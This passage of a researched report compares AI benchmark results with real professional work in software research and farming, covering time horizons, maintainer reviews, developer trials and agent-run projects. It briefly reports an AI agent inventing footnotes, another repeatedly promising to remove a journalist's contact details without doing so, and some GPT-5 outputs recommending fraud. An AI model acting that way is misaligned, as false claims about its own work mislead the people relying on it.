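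On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models at the minimal level rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project this forward by assuming that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) keep growing by the same factor each year. Going from 60% to 70% raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Another four and a half years at that pace would raise them to 11.5, or a success rate of 92%. The published projection for 2030 is 88% to 97%, depending on the length of the task. It is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality.

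The title refers to how success changes with task length. If success drops steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly succeeds at a band of tasks that its predecessor failed, like a wave breaking, whereas if it drops slowly, each new model does a little better on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. The survey found a slow drop, with a tenfold increase in task length lowering a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points. The slope in METR's original data implies a drop of about 26 points.

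Because the curve is so flat, a small improvement in success rates greatly increases the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. In the survey, that length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure, although the success rate itself rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. On a curve as steep as METR's, the same improvement in the odds would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. A doubling time from one field is a poor guide to another unless the curves have similar slopes.

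They call the projection an upper bound because growth in compute and better algorithms may slow. They also warn that the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve near 100%, although one alternative shape gave similar numbers. The tasks leave out opening files, using software and going back and forth with other people. The ratings measure whether an experienced worker would accept a text, which isn't quite the same as whether the text would work if someone relied on it.

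The results by occupation show why task scores can't be read as job scores. The success rate is highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest for legal work, at 50%. But AI is not closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers. The survey covers only the part of a mechanic's job that can be done in writing. Similarly, its 68% for farming, fishing and forestry does not measure manual work.

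### Programs that pass their tests

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because an experienced professional can review the same work that an automatic test checks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the code), and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. In an actual project, the patch would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the shared code.

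For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of those. Because reviewers' judgements vary this much, METR measured the AI patches against 68% instead of 100%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem.

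The human versions of these patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the difficulty of long projects doesn't explain these rejections. The comparison puts the models at one disadvantage, because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the sample dates from September 2025.

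A patch that a maintainer accepts can still take longer to produce with AI than without it. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Developers also misjudged how much AI was helping them, which METR (2025) considered a much more robust lesson of the trial than the slowdown.

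The slowdown finding is out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off people who disliked working without AI.

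The first trial therefore shows that high benchmark scores coexisted with slower work in early 2025. The second shows that this relationship had probably changed within a year, but it doesn't show by how much.

### What happens between a test and a job

In a test, someone has already worked out what needs doing. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Professionals routinely get requests that leave out such details, and many have spent years learning what their clients and colleagues want.

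METR's time horizons have a related limit, because the people METR timed were new to the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to new hires and outside contractors. Employees who know the project have the largest advantage over newcomers in work that depends on past decisions nobody wrote down, and GDPval excludes tasks that require much knowledge of this kind.

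Someone also has to check the result, and benchmarks rarely include the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task by hand

On the 220 tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to check a model's version. GPT-5 took less than five minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person, and won 39% of the comparisons. If the expert checks every attempt and redoes the task when the model's version loses, the expected time is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. A model that won half the comparisons would save 22%. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if the expert still checked everything. The formula assumes that a failed attempt is useless, which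 understates the saving, but it also leaves out mistakes that the expert misses, which overstates it.

When other experts examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its products in those comparisons as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of the time, so this amounts to just under 2% of all its products. At that rate, an employee who completed five such tasks a week would make a catastrophic mistake about every eleven weeks. A win rate counts that mistake the same as a badly formatted table, but an employer would consider it far more serious and might keep a person in charge of the work because of it.

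Errors also accumulate when tasks depend on one another. The survey projection gives a rough success rate of 92% for 2030. If a piece of work consisted of 20 such tasks, and failures were independent and nobody corrected them, all 20 would succeed only 19% of the time. An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would do much better, but separate one-off tasks can't measure that ability.

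Finally, the tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up a whole job. If AI does 90% of someone's work instantly and the person still has to do the other 10%, the job can go at most ten times as fast. A writer at Epoch AI found that the hardest tasks for AI are not always the ones people expect. In early 2026 he gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. Claude Code built a working web page for a complicated economic model, which would have taken a person several days, but its results were wrong and features were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of comments he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. The third task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which normally takes him two hours of dull work. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

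He gave AI even odds of succeeding at these tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029, but did not expect to lose his job then. Once AI can prepare good questions for a podcast, for instance, the scarce skill becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasters who predict when AI will do a job by looking only at the tasks it involves today will therefore tend to pick too early a date. He chose the three tasks himself, and the tools he used are not the best available now, so the tasks illustrate the problem but don't measure it well.

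### Whether the gap only delays the date

Even if all this is true, it could make little difference to a forecast. If real work is harder for AI than benchmark work by a constant factor, its trend runs parallel to the benchmark trend, and the forecaster only has to add a fixed number of doublings. Epoch AI reports that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through web pages, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but grow at about the same rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. It delays the forecast date by 2.9 to 3.6 years at the 196-day doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, or by 19 to 24 months at the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

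So even a hundredfold gap is not by itself a reason to expect professional-level AI decades later than the benchmarks suggest. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks, which supports this argument. The argument fails if AI improves more slowly at professional work than on benchmarks, because the delay then grows the further away the milestone is.

METR's July 2025 comparison suggests that rates of progress differ across fields. METR describes the trends in other fields as similarly exponential, but the doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. Going from a one-hour horizon to a month of work takes 7.4 doublings, or a year and a half at the fastest rate and ten and a half years at the slowest. The starting points differ as well. In an example from *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, the best systems then available succeeded little more than 40% of the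 time on simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes. The same generation of systems could find a fact within seconds in texts that would take a person days to read.

Some of the variation in doubling times may come from the flat-curve effect in the survey. As Mertens and colleagues note, METR did not report how steeply success falls with task length in each field, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the variation the effect explains. But the effect would have to be large to explain the whole range of 2.5 to 17 months. A forecast for one profession should therefore use a growth rate from similar work, where one exists, instead of the software trend plus a correction.

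It is less clear whether the gap is constant within software. In the maintainer review, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, which suggests a widening gap. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best of their time. The gap narrowed on one of the three projects. Naam's comparison with company data also suggests a widening gap, but for different work.

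Percentage points are also the wrong unit for this question, because the gap in points can widen and then narrow while the lag stays the same. If success on real work always lagged the benchmark by exactly three doublings of task length, with a curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's, a benchmark score of 10% would correspond to a real success rate of 3%, a gap of seven points. The gap would be 27 points at a benchmark score of 50% and ten points at 95%. A constant lag would therefore produce a widening gap during the years when scores pass through the middle of the scale.

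A better test is to measure the time lag between automatic test scores and maintainers' acceptance of patches. If models pass 40% of the automatic tests in one year and maintainers accept 40% of their patches a year later, the lag at that level is one year. If the lag at 60% is also one year, it is constant, but if it is two years, acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores. Measuring the lag requires the same tasks and reviewing standard for several generations of models, including those of 2026, and models should be able to respond to comments as a human programmer would. Running every new model on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would give a similar series for office and freelance work. To measure the effect on productivity, METR is considering fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, so that developers can't keep their most AI-friendly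 tasks out of the trial.

The gap could also shrink. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files as images, a fault that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared and its win rate rose by five points. People can fix faults like this as soon as they notice them, without a better model. Missing context is harder to fix, and it probably matters more in longer jobs. A newcomer can often do a one-hour task well from good instructions, but a project lasting several months depends increasingly on decisions made along the way, so a constant gap on short tasks would not show that the gap stays the same for long projects.

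## Long software projects done end to end

In early 2026 AI agents began to produce software that would take a person months to write, while METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours. Someone could specify exactly what these programs should do, and a computer could check most of it. Few long projects are as easy to specify and check, so a forecaster has to decide how far these successes generalize to other projects.

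### Software that would take a person months

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra describes AI agents writing a web browser, writing a C compiler (which translates C code into processor instructions), and porting a giant game. She thinks each project would take a person working alone many weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people had expected, and better than a 12-hour time horizon suggested. In another 2026 project, a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read carefully, so only tests could show whether the code worked.

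Projects like these suit agents because existing software provides a standard for correct behavior. A port should behave like the original, and a developer can compare a new compiler's output with that of older ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt finds that agents are especially good at replicating an existing program with some improvement, such as more speed or better security.

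He also ran two such projects himself, each of which he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to aim for, how to measure success and which tools to use. The agents then did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to or even beat a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code quality was low.

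Twelve months is a third of a three-year project, and three months is less than 1% of a thirty-year one, so at best the agents completed a substantial part of these projects. They also needed occasional help because they chose poor priorities, stopped before trying any serious improvements, and didn't tidy their code without reminders. Greenblatt expects 15 minutes of advice a day would improve the results considerably, since many of the mistakes are obvious even to someone who hardly knows the project.

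The agent produces these results by writing a set of tests, running them, fixing whatever fails and starting again. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. This loop works when tests take few resources to run, when a failed test shows what needs fixing, and when the program improves in small steps. Greenblatt thinks it works less well for software that depends on clever algorithms or on many computers acting at once.

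He estimates that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on tasks of this kind, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost. His best guess is that this is 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected a factor of four. He attributes most of the difference to the kind of task and less to his software for coordinating agents. At 90% reliability, he expected the horizon to be only hours or days even at the end of the year. He has not named his two projects, so nobody else can check how much of the work was useful.

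### Cotra's case that long projects are bundles of short ones

Greenblatt's agents got through months of work by repeating much shorter steps. Cotra suggests that this could work for most long software projects, because people can divide work more easily the longer it is.

Two people can hardly share a one-hour task such as fixing a failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last one. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they affect one another. A month-long project divides fairly well, and a team would nearly always break a project of several years into stages and work on many parts at once. Struggling with one mathematical conjecture for a year may be a true year-long task, but Cotra thinks most year-long software projects consist of tasks that take a few weeks.

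If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would work as managers, dividing up the project, and others would do the parts. All of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

Whether agents can complete a long project by splitting it into shorter tasks depends on why they fail. A project that takes one person a year contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. An agent that succeeds at 80% of such tasks would get all 25 right on the first attempt in less than 1% of projects. If failures are random and a manager agent notices every one, allowing up to three attempts per task raises the success rate to 99.2% per task and about 82% for the whole project.

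But Greenblatt points out that a 50% success rate mostly reflects some tasks being much harder for the agent than others. If failures at an 80% success rate have the same cause, the agent might fail five of the 25 tasks however often it tried. The project would then stall unless the manager found a way around all five.

Cotra doubts that her argument fully works. People on well-organised projects still benefit from understanding the larger purpose, which task lists only partly capture. It might take two months to divide a six-month project precisely enough for people without that understanding to carry it out. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could write far more documentation and track more detail than a human team would. She thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

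A METR staff member has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. For example, two tasks might each take one person a year, but a team could finish one in six weeks by working on its parts at the same time, while extra people would hardly speed up the other. The two tasks are equally hard on METR's current scale, but the second is much harder when measured by team time.

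For tasks of up to about 20 hours, team time and solo time are nearly the same, so METR's earlier results don't show which is the better measure. If team time is better, steady progress by AI would make the horizon in solo time rise faster and faster as tasks get longer. Testing this directly would be expensive, since METR would have to pay whole teams to do projects that already cost a lot with one person.

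### Newman's case that they are not

Steve Newman, who co-founded the start-up whose product became Google Docs, argues against this view of long projects in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. He wrote the Second Thoughts essay in late 2025 in response to earlier versions of the argument.

The bundle argument requires that one worker can hand over a finished part without losing anything important. Newman replies that a programmer who writes one part of a system also picks up ideas about the rest, such as a trick for testing the code or a small doubt about the design. Twenty such doubts may eventually lead the programmer to rethink the whole approach. An agent that forgets everything once its part is done can't learn this way. Cotra's detailed records would help, but only with things an agent already recognises as worth writing down.

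The argument also assumes that the skills needed for a month of work are enough for much longer projects. Newman compares two projects he worked on. Writely, the first version of Google Docs, took three people four months, or one person-year. They could keep the entire system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they arose. Scalyr, a service for searching the records that large web applications produce, took ten years and a team that grew to dozens of engineers, or roughly 100 person-years. It ran on thousands of servers, so fixing faults one at a time was impractical, and the engineers had to find single changes that eliminated a whole category of faults.

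Newman says he could not have done this when he built Writely, and that the habits that worked there would often have been harmful at Scalyr. He had learned from other large projects at Google and from years of working on Scalyr's own system. More practice on small projects would not have taught him the same things. He adds that large projects require three abilities that AI lacked in 2025: picking out relevant details from a mass of information, continuing to learn on the job, and noticing which of one's own methods are failing.

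His evidence is two projects from one career, and Scalyr was hard partly because he was running a business. When its largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new strategy. People could make that decision and still leave all the engineering to agents. But finding the common cause behind a month of faults is engineering, and his objection is most convincing for that kind of work.

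Greenblatt's agents kept making progress through many months' worth of work, which fits Cotra's argument, but they also lost track of the project as a whole, which fits Newman's. The experiments cannot settle the dispute, because the projects, at 3 to 12 months of work, were no bigger than Writely, and Newman claims that AI able to manage a project of that size would still struggle with a much larger one.

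Newman considers software engineering fully automated only when AI can handle projects of 100 person-years or more. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's chart covers jobs of a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee projects for months or years. When Newman wrote, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. He counted about 16 doublings in task length from there to 100 person-years, which would take until early 2035 if each doubling took seven months, or until the early 2030s if each took four. He added a few years for models to go from a 50% success rate to full competence.

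The table repeats his calculation from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, again at 50% success.

| Level required | Hours of work | Doublings | At 3.6 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 80-hour task | 80 | 1.0 | December 2026 | April 2027 |
| A project like Writely | 2,000 | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| A project like Scalyr | 200,000 | 12.3 | May 2030 | November 2033 |

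Cotra's argument depends on agents that succeed consistently, so a 50% success rate is too low for her threshold. If Astra's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, requiring 80% success adds two doublings to each row. Agents would then reach her threshold in July 2027 at the faster pace or June 2028 at the slower one. Cotra's and Newman's thresholds are 11.3 doublings apart regardless of the success rate, or 3.4 years at the faster pace and 6.6 at the slower one.

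AI research may need a lower threshold than other software work. A reader of Newman's essay who does research on language models commented that the average project in the field lasts three or four months and that even major ones rarely exceed nine. The reader expected that by 2028 AI would be able to automate projects that would take two or three people three to six months, which is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work, about the size of Writely.

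### Work without a clear test

Large research projects also involve deciding what is worth doing, and here the evidence is less favourable to agents. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. In the same summary, METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" for evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, but both can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. In that case, models improved noticeably within a year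 but did not yet save the researchers any work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that poor judgement was also the biggest obstacle when he had agents carry out small AI safety research projects. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or judged something to be good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which in effect meant more low-value work. With that help, they completed parts of relatively straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks.

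A clear score does not help much when progress depends on new ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimates that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, and most of that time goes into ideas that fail.

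METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, for computing and running costs, to try to beat the March 2026 record. It also estimated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is the cheaper choice only below that budget. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

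Agents in this test had the easily obtained, exact feedback that makes Greenblatt's loop work, but larger budgets did not lead to steady progress. METR considers the human cost very uncertain. The contest was also already highly optimised, so easy improvements were scarce. Greenblatt saw similar results on a well-optimised problem in AI research, where his agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

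Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving considerably more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. If he is right, a forecaster who extends the trend for software will predict too early a date for projects that need both.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published how often agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. These tasks are much shorter than the projects above, but nobody designed them as tests.

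At OpenAI, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

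Agents often needed help to succeed. In data OpenAI published in September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what researchers used agents for.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours. Those longer horizons come from converting the models' general capability scores into working time, and METR did not measure them.

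Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's data imply because it includes his allowance for flawed requests and faulty tools. He says uncertainty about this allowance hardly affects his conclusions. Google has published figures for only one period, so we can't tell whether the gap at Google is growing.

At OpenAI, the answer depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two rates OpenAI published for each month gives a rough estimate, assuming the two groups of tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

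| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

METR's 50% horizon rose from about 12 hours in February to about 40 in September. It was 14 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at the start and 18 times as long at the end, which is hardly a change given how uncertain the 12-hour figure is. At 80%, the internal horizon barely grew, which fits Naam's claim that it has fallen further behind the forecasts. The 80% figures are less reliable because they are extrapolated from much longer tasks, so their agreement with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck. If they are roughly right, agents became much better at tasks they usually failed in March, but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

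Some of the gap also comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR timed newcomers to the code, whereas the companies may be estimating an expert's time, and an expert could be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Greenblatt guessed a factor of two or three for randomly chosen tasks at AI companies. Ten is the top of the range, so the correction could be much smaller.

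### How the choice of tasks affects the comparison

METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, and Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Time horizons measured on tasks like these will therefore tend to be longer than horizons for the full range of work at a company.

OpenAI's tasks are not a random sample of that work either, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. OpenAI says the researchers have handed over longer and higher-level tasks as agents have improved. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the success rates understate the agents' improvement, and some of the widening gap Naam describes comes from researchers giving agents harder tasks.

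For its September chart, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended work is probably harder to classify, so leaving it out would make agents look more successful than they are and make Naam's gap too small.

A change in the mix of work can look like a change in ability. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to serve models. If the tasks are split evenly between the two, the average success rate is 52%. If monitoring falls to a fifth of the tasks, the average drops to 36%, even though the agents have not changed.

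An agent in charge of a whole project couldn't choose its tasks this way. It would have to plan the work, write the difficult code and judge the results, as well as monitor the training runs. A company-wide average that includes many easy tasks therefore probably overstates the agent's chance of finishing.

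## Farming and other physical work

A farmer has to get every task done, including those that don't suit a machine, because even a perfectly planted and weeded crop is worth nothing if nobody harvests it. Farm work also ranges from office tasks, which language models already do fairly well, to driving, lifting and repairs outdoors, so AI's performance over a whole growing season would show how far progress on computer tasks carries over to physical ones.

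### A corn season, part by part

The table collects examples of automation in American crop growing from 2025 and 2026. No single farm combined them all.

| Part of the season | What ran without a person | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An AI agent made daily checks and recommended a soil treatment | Made the decisions and laid out the route for each field |
| Buying | An AI agent emailed people who lease out land | Bought the machinery and dealt with the bank |
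| Planting | A tractor planted for up to 20 hours a day | Brought seed and fuel, approved each move between fields |
| Weeding | Robots cut weeds between the rows | Ran and serviced the robots |
| Repair | Sensors sent alerts | Did the repairs |
| Harvest | Nothing on the farm with the driverless planter | Drove the combine |
| Sale | An AI agent looked for partners | Everything else |

The planting example comes from Quint Pottinger, who grows about 2,000 acres of row crops in Kentucky. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes him as the first in the country to do so. No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* reports the Kentucky Department of Agriculture's narrower claim that he was the first in the state and joined fewer than 50 farms nationwide.

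Pottinger, the farmer in PBS's *Driverless tractor helps Kentucky farmer boost efficiency*, fitted a Sabanto kit to a small John Deere tractor. Satellite positioning keeps each pass accurate to a centimetre, and cameras and sensors detect obstacles. He plans the passes in advance and starts the tractor by phone at about 6 a.m., and it plants until around midnight. When it finishes a field, it sends him pictures and waits for his approval before crossing into the next one, and again before planting. Sabanto recommends that someone check the tractor every four hours, and he refills the seed and fuel during these checks. When the seed was not going in at the right depth, he changed the gear and slowed the tractor from 3.5 to 2.8 miles an hour.

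Without people, this tractor would stop at the edge of its first field. So even the most automated part of the farming season falls short of what Cotra calls adequacy, the ability of machines alone to produce at least some output.

The main gain was in cost. A driverless tractor can work slowly for very long days, so a small one is enough. Pottinger spent about $200,000 on the tractor, planter and kit, compared with an estimated $750,000 for his old equipment. The gain in speed is less certain. He says he now plants about 100 acres a day instead of 70, but he planted 850 acres of corn in ten and a half days, which is only 81 acres a day. According to *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026), his old planters needed 23 days for the whole crop, which is 87 acres a day if the acreage was the same.

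Pottinger says people kept telling him that autonomous planting was five to ten years away, when the satellite positioning, sensors and internet connection it needed already existed. Forecasts about physical work can put the date too late as well as too early. But because autonomous planting depended on these technologies, forecasters could have learned little about its date by extending software trends.

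Weeding robots are also on sale. Greenfield Robotics' machines use cameras to follow crop rows and cut weeds near the ground, day and night. They are sold out for 2026 across 16 states, according to Green Matters' *He Watched His Father Farm With Chemicals for Decades* (2026). The article reads like publicity for the company and doesn't report how many weeds the robots miss or how often they get stuck.

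Harvesting shows how long a working demonstration can take to reach ordinary farms. *Kinze exhibits robotic technology to operate tractor-grain cart* (McMahon, 2011) reports that in July 2011 the manufacturer Kinze showed dealers a driverless tractor that pulled a grain cart alongside a combine. In 2017 the Hands Free Hectare project at Harper Adams University in England grew a whole crop of spring barley without anyone setting foot in the field. The team put an open-source drone autopilot into a small tractor and an old combine, which drilled, sprayed and harvested without drivers. Drones and a small ground vehicle collected pictures and samples.

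People did the rest of the work from outside the field. An agronomist studied the samples and decided what to spray, and others filled the machines and stood ready to stop them. The hectare yielded about 4.5 tonnes of spring barley, somewhat less than the five to six tonnes typical in Britain, and about 6.5 tonnes of wheat the next year. The project proved that existing machines could do the fieldwork on one flat hectare with engineers at hand, but nine years later Pottinger still has a driver in his combine.

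Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, aims to offer a fully autonomous system for growing corn and soybeans by 2030. It started in 2022 with tillage, which breaks up the soil before planting. In January 2025 it presented a second-generation tillage kit with 16 cameras and a driverless tractor for spraying orchards. Tillage is probably among the easiest field jobs to automate, because the machine carries no seed and missing a strip does little harm. To reach its goal, Deere would still have to add planting and harvesting, and even that system may not include refilling or repairing the machines.

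### Claude as farm manager

An AI system could also take over the decisions and leave the physical work to people. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein started a project called Proof of Corn in January 2026 after the investor Fred Wilson told him that AI can write code but can't affect the physical world. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) describes how Goldstein set up an agent named Farmer Fred, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to organise growing sweet corn and selling it at a New York market by 2 August. The variety takes 80 days to mature, so someone had to plant it by about the middle of May.

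By spring the agent had made more than a hundred daily checks, spent $12.99 on a web address and emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes. The project's website described the agent as fully autonomous, but the agent wrote in its emails that Goldstein and two colleagues were the real authorities. One potential adviser refused to take advice about soil from a computer, so Goldstein spent an hour on the phone repeating what the agent had already written. The agent also failed at the simple digital task of removing Xu's contact details from the website. It promised her three times that it would, but traces remained.

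The project planted seeds, but Xu wrote in spring, well before the August deadline, so we can't tell from her account whether it harvested or sold any corn. Even a successful sale would have shown only that an agent can help coordinate people who already know how to farm.

Claude has had more success with a single tomato plant. According to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*, Claude decides how much to water the plant in Martin DeVido's project, using a camera and readings of soil moisture and leaf temperature, but DeVido plants the seedlings himself. Anthropic's event programme, *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), claims 100 days with "zero human intervention", although it also mentions a crash on day 30. Watering one plant requires only a few kinds of action, and DeVido could build equipment for each, but a farm requires far more, including some that nobody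 foresees.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Self-sufficient AI would have to do all physical work of this kind, from mining to chipmaking. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate moderated by Clara Collier, Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

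Part of the disagreement is about robots' hands. Lee doubts that any current robot comes close to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can grip something without crushing it. Collier raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals a robot would need to learn from. She also mentioned the usual reply, that other sensors could make up for the missing ones, as lidar and radar make up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars. Cotra suspects that the AI in today's robots is worse than their hardware, and that better AI would therefore make existing robots much more useful.

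The Kentucky farm gives some support to each view. Tractors and planters existed for decades before a kit made them driverless, as we would expect from Cotra's view. The remaining jobs, such as refilling and repairs, mostly require hands. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

Lee puts at least as much weight on durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He cites a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are not everywhere, even though the hardware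 already worked. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back.

Cotra asked whether forecasters could extend the production curve once everyone agreed the robots were good enough. Lee agreed that this would work for manufacturing volume and cost, but not for how often robots break down.

He also expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs and people to do the rest, because a fixed robot with a human helper is cheaper than a humanoid. The remaining work is scattered, so a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. When Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could keep a largely robotic AI civilisation running, he thought it would take far more, possibly tens of millions. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work, much as language models trained on very broad data learned coding, essay writing and history at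 around the same time.

Lee illustrates tacit knowledge by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work before the specialists are gone, because it is valuable, and that more capable AI will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer depends on companies automating the physical work while there are still people to learn from, and her ten-year forecast assumes that they will.

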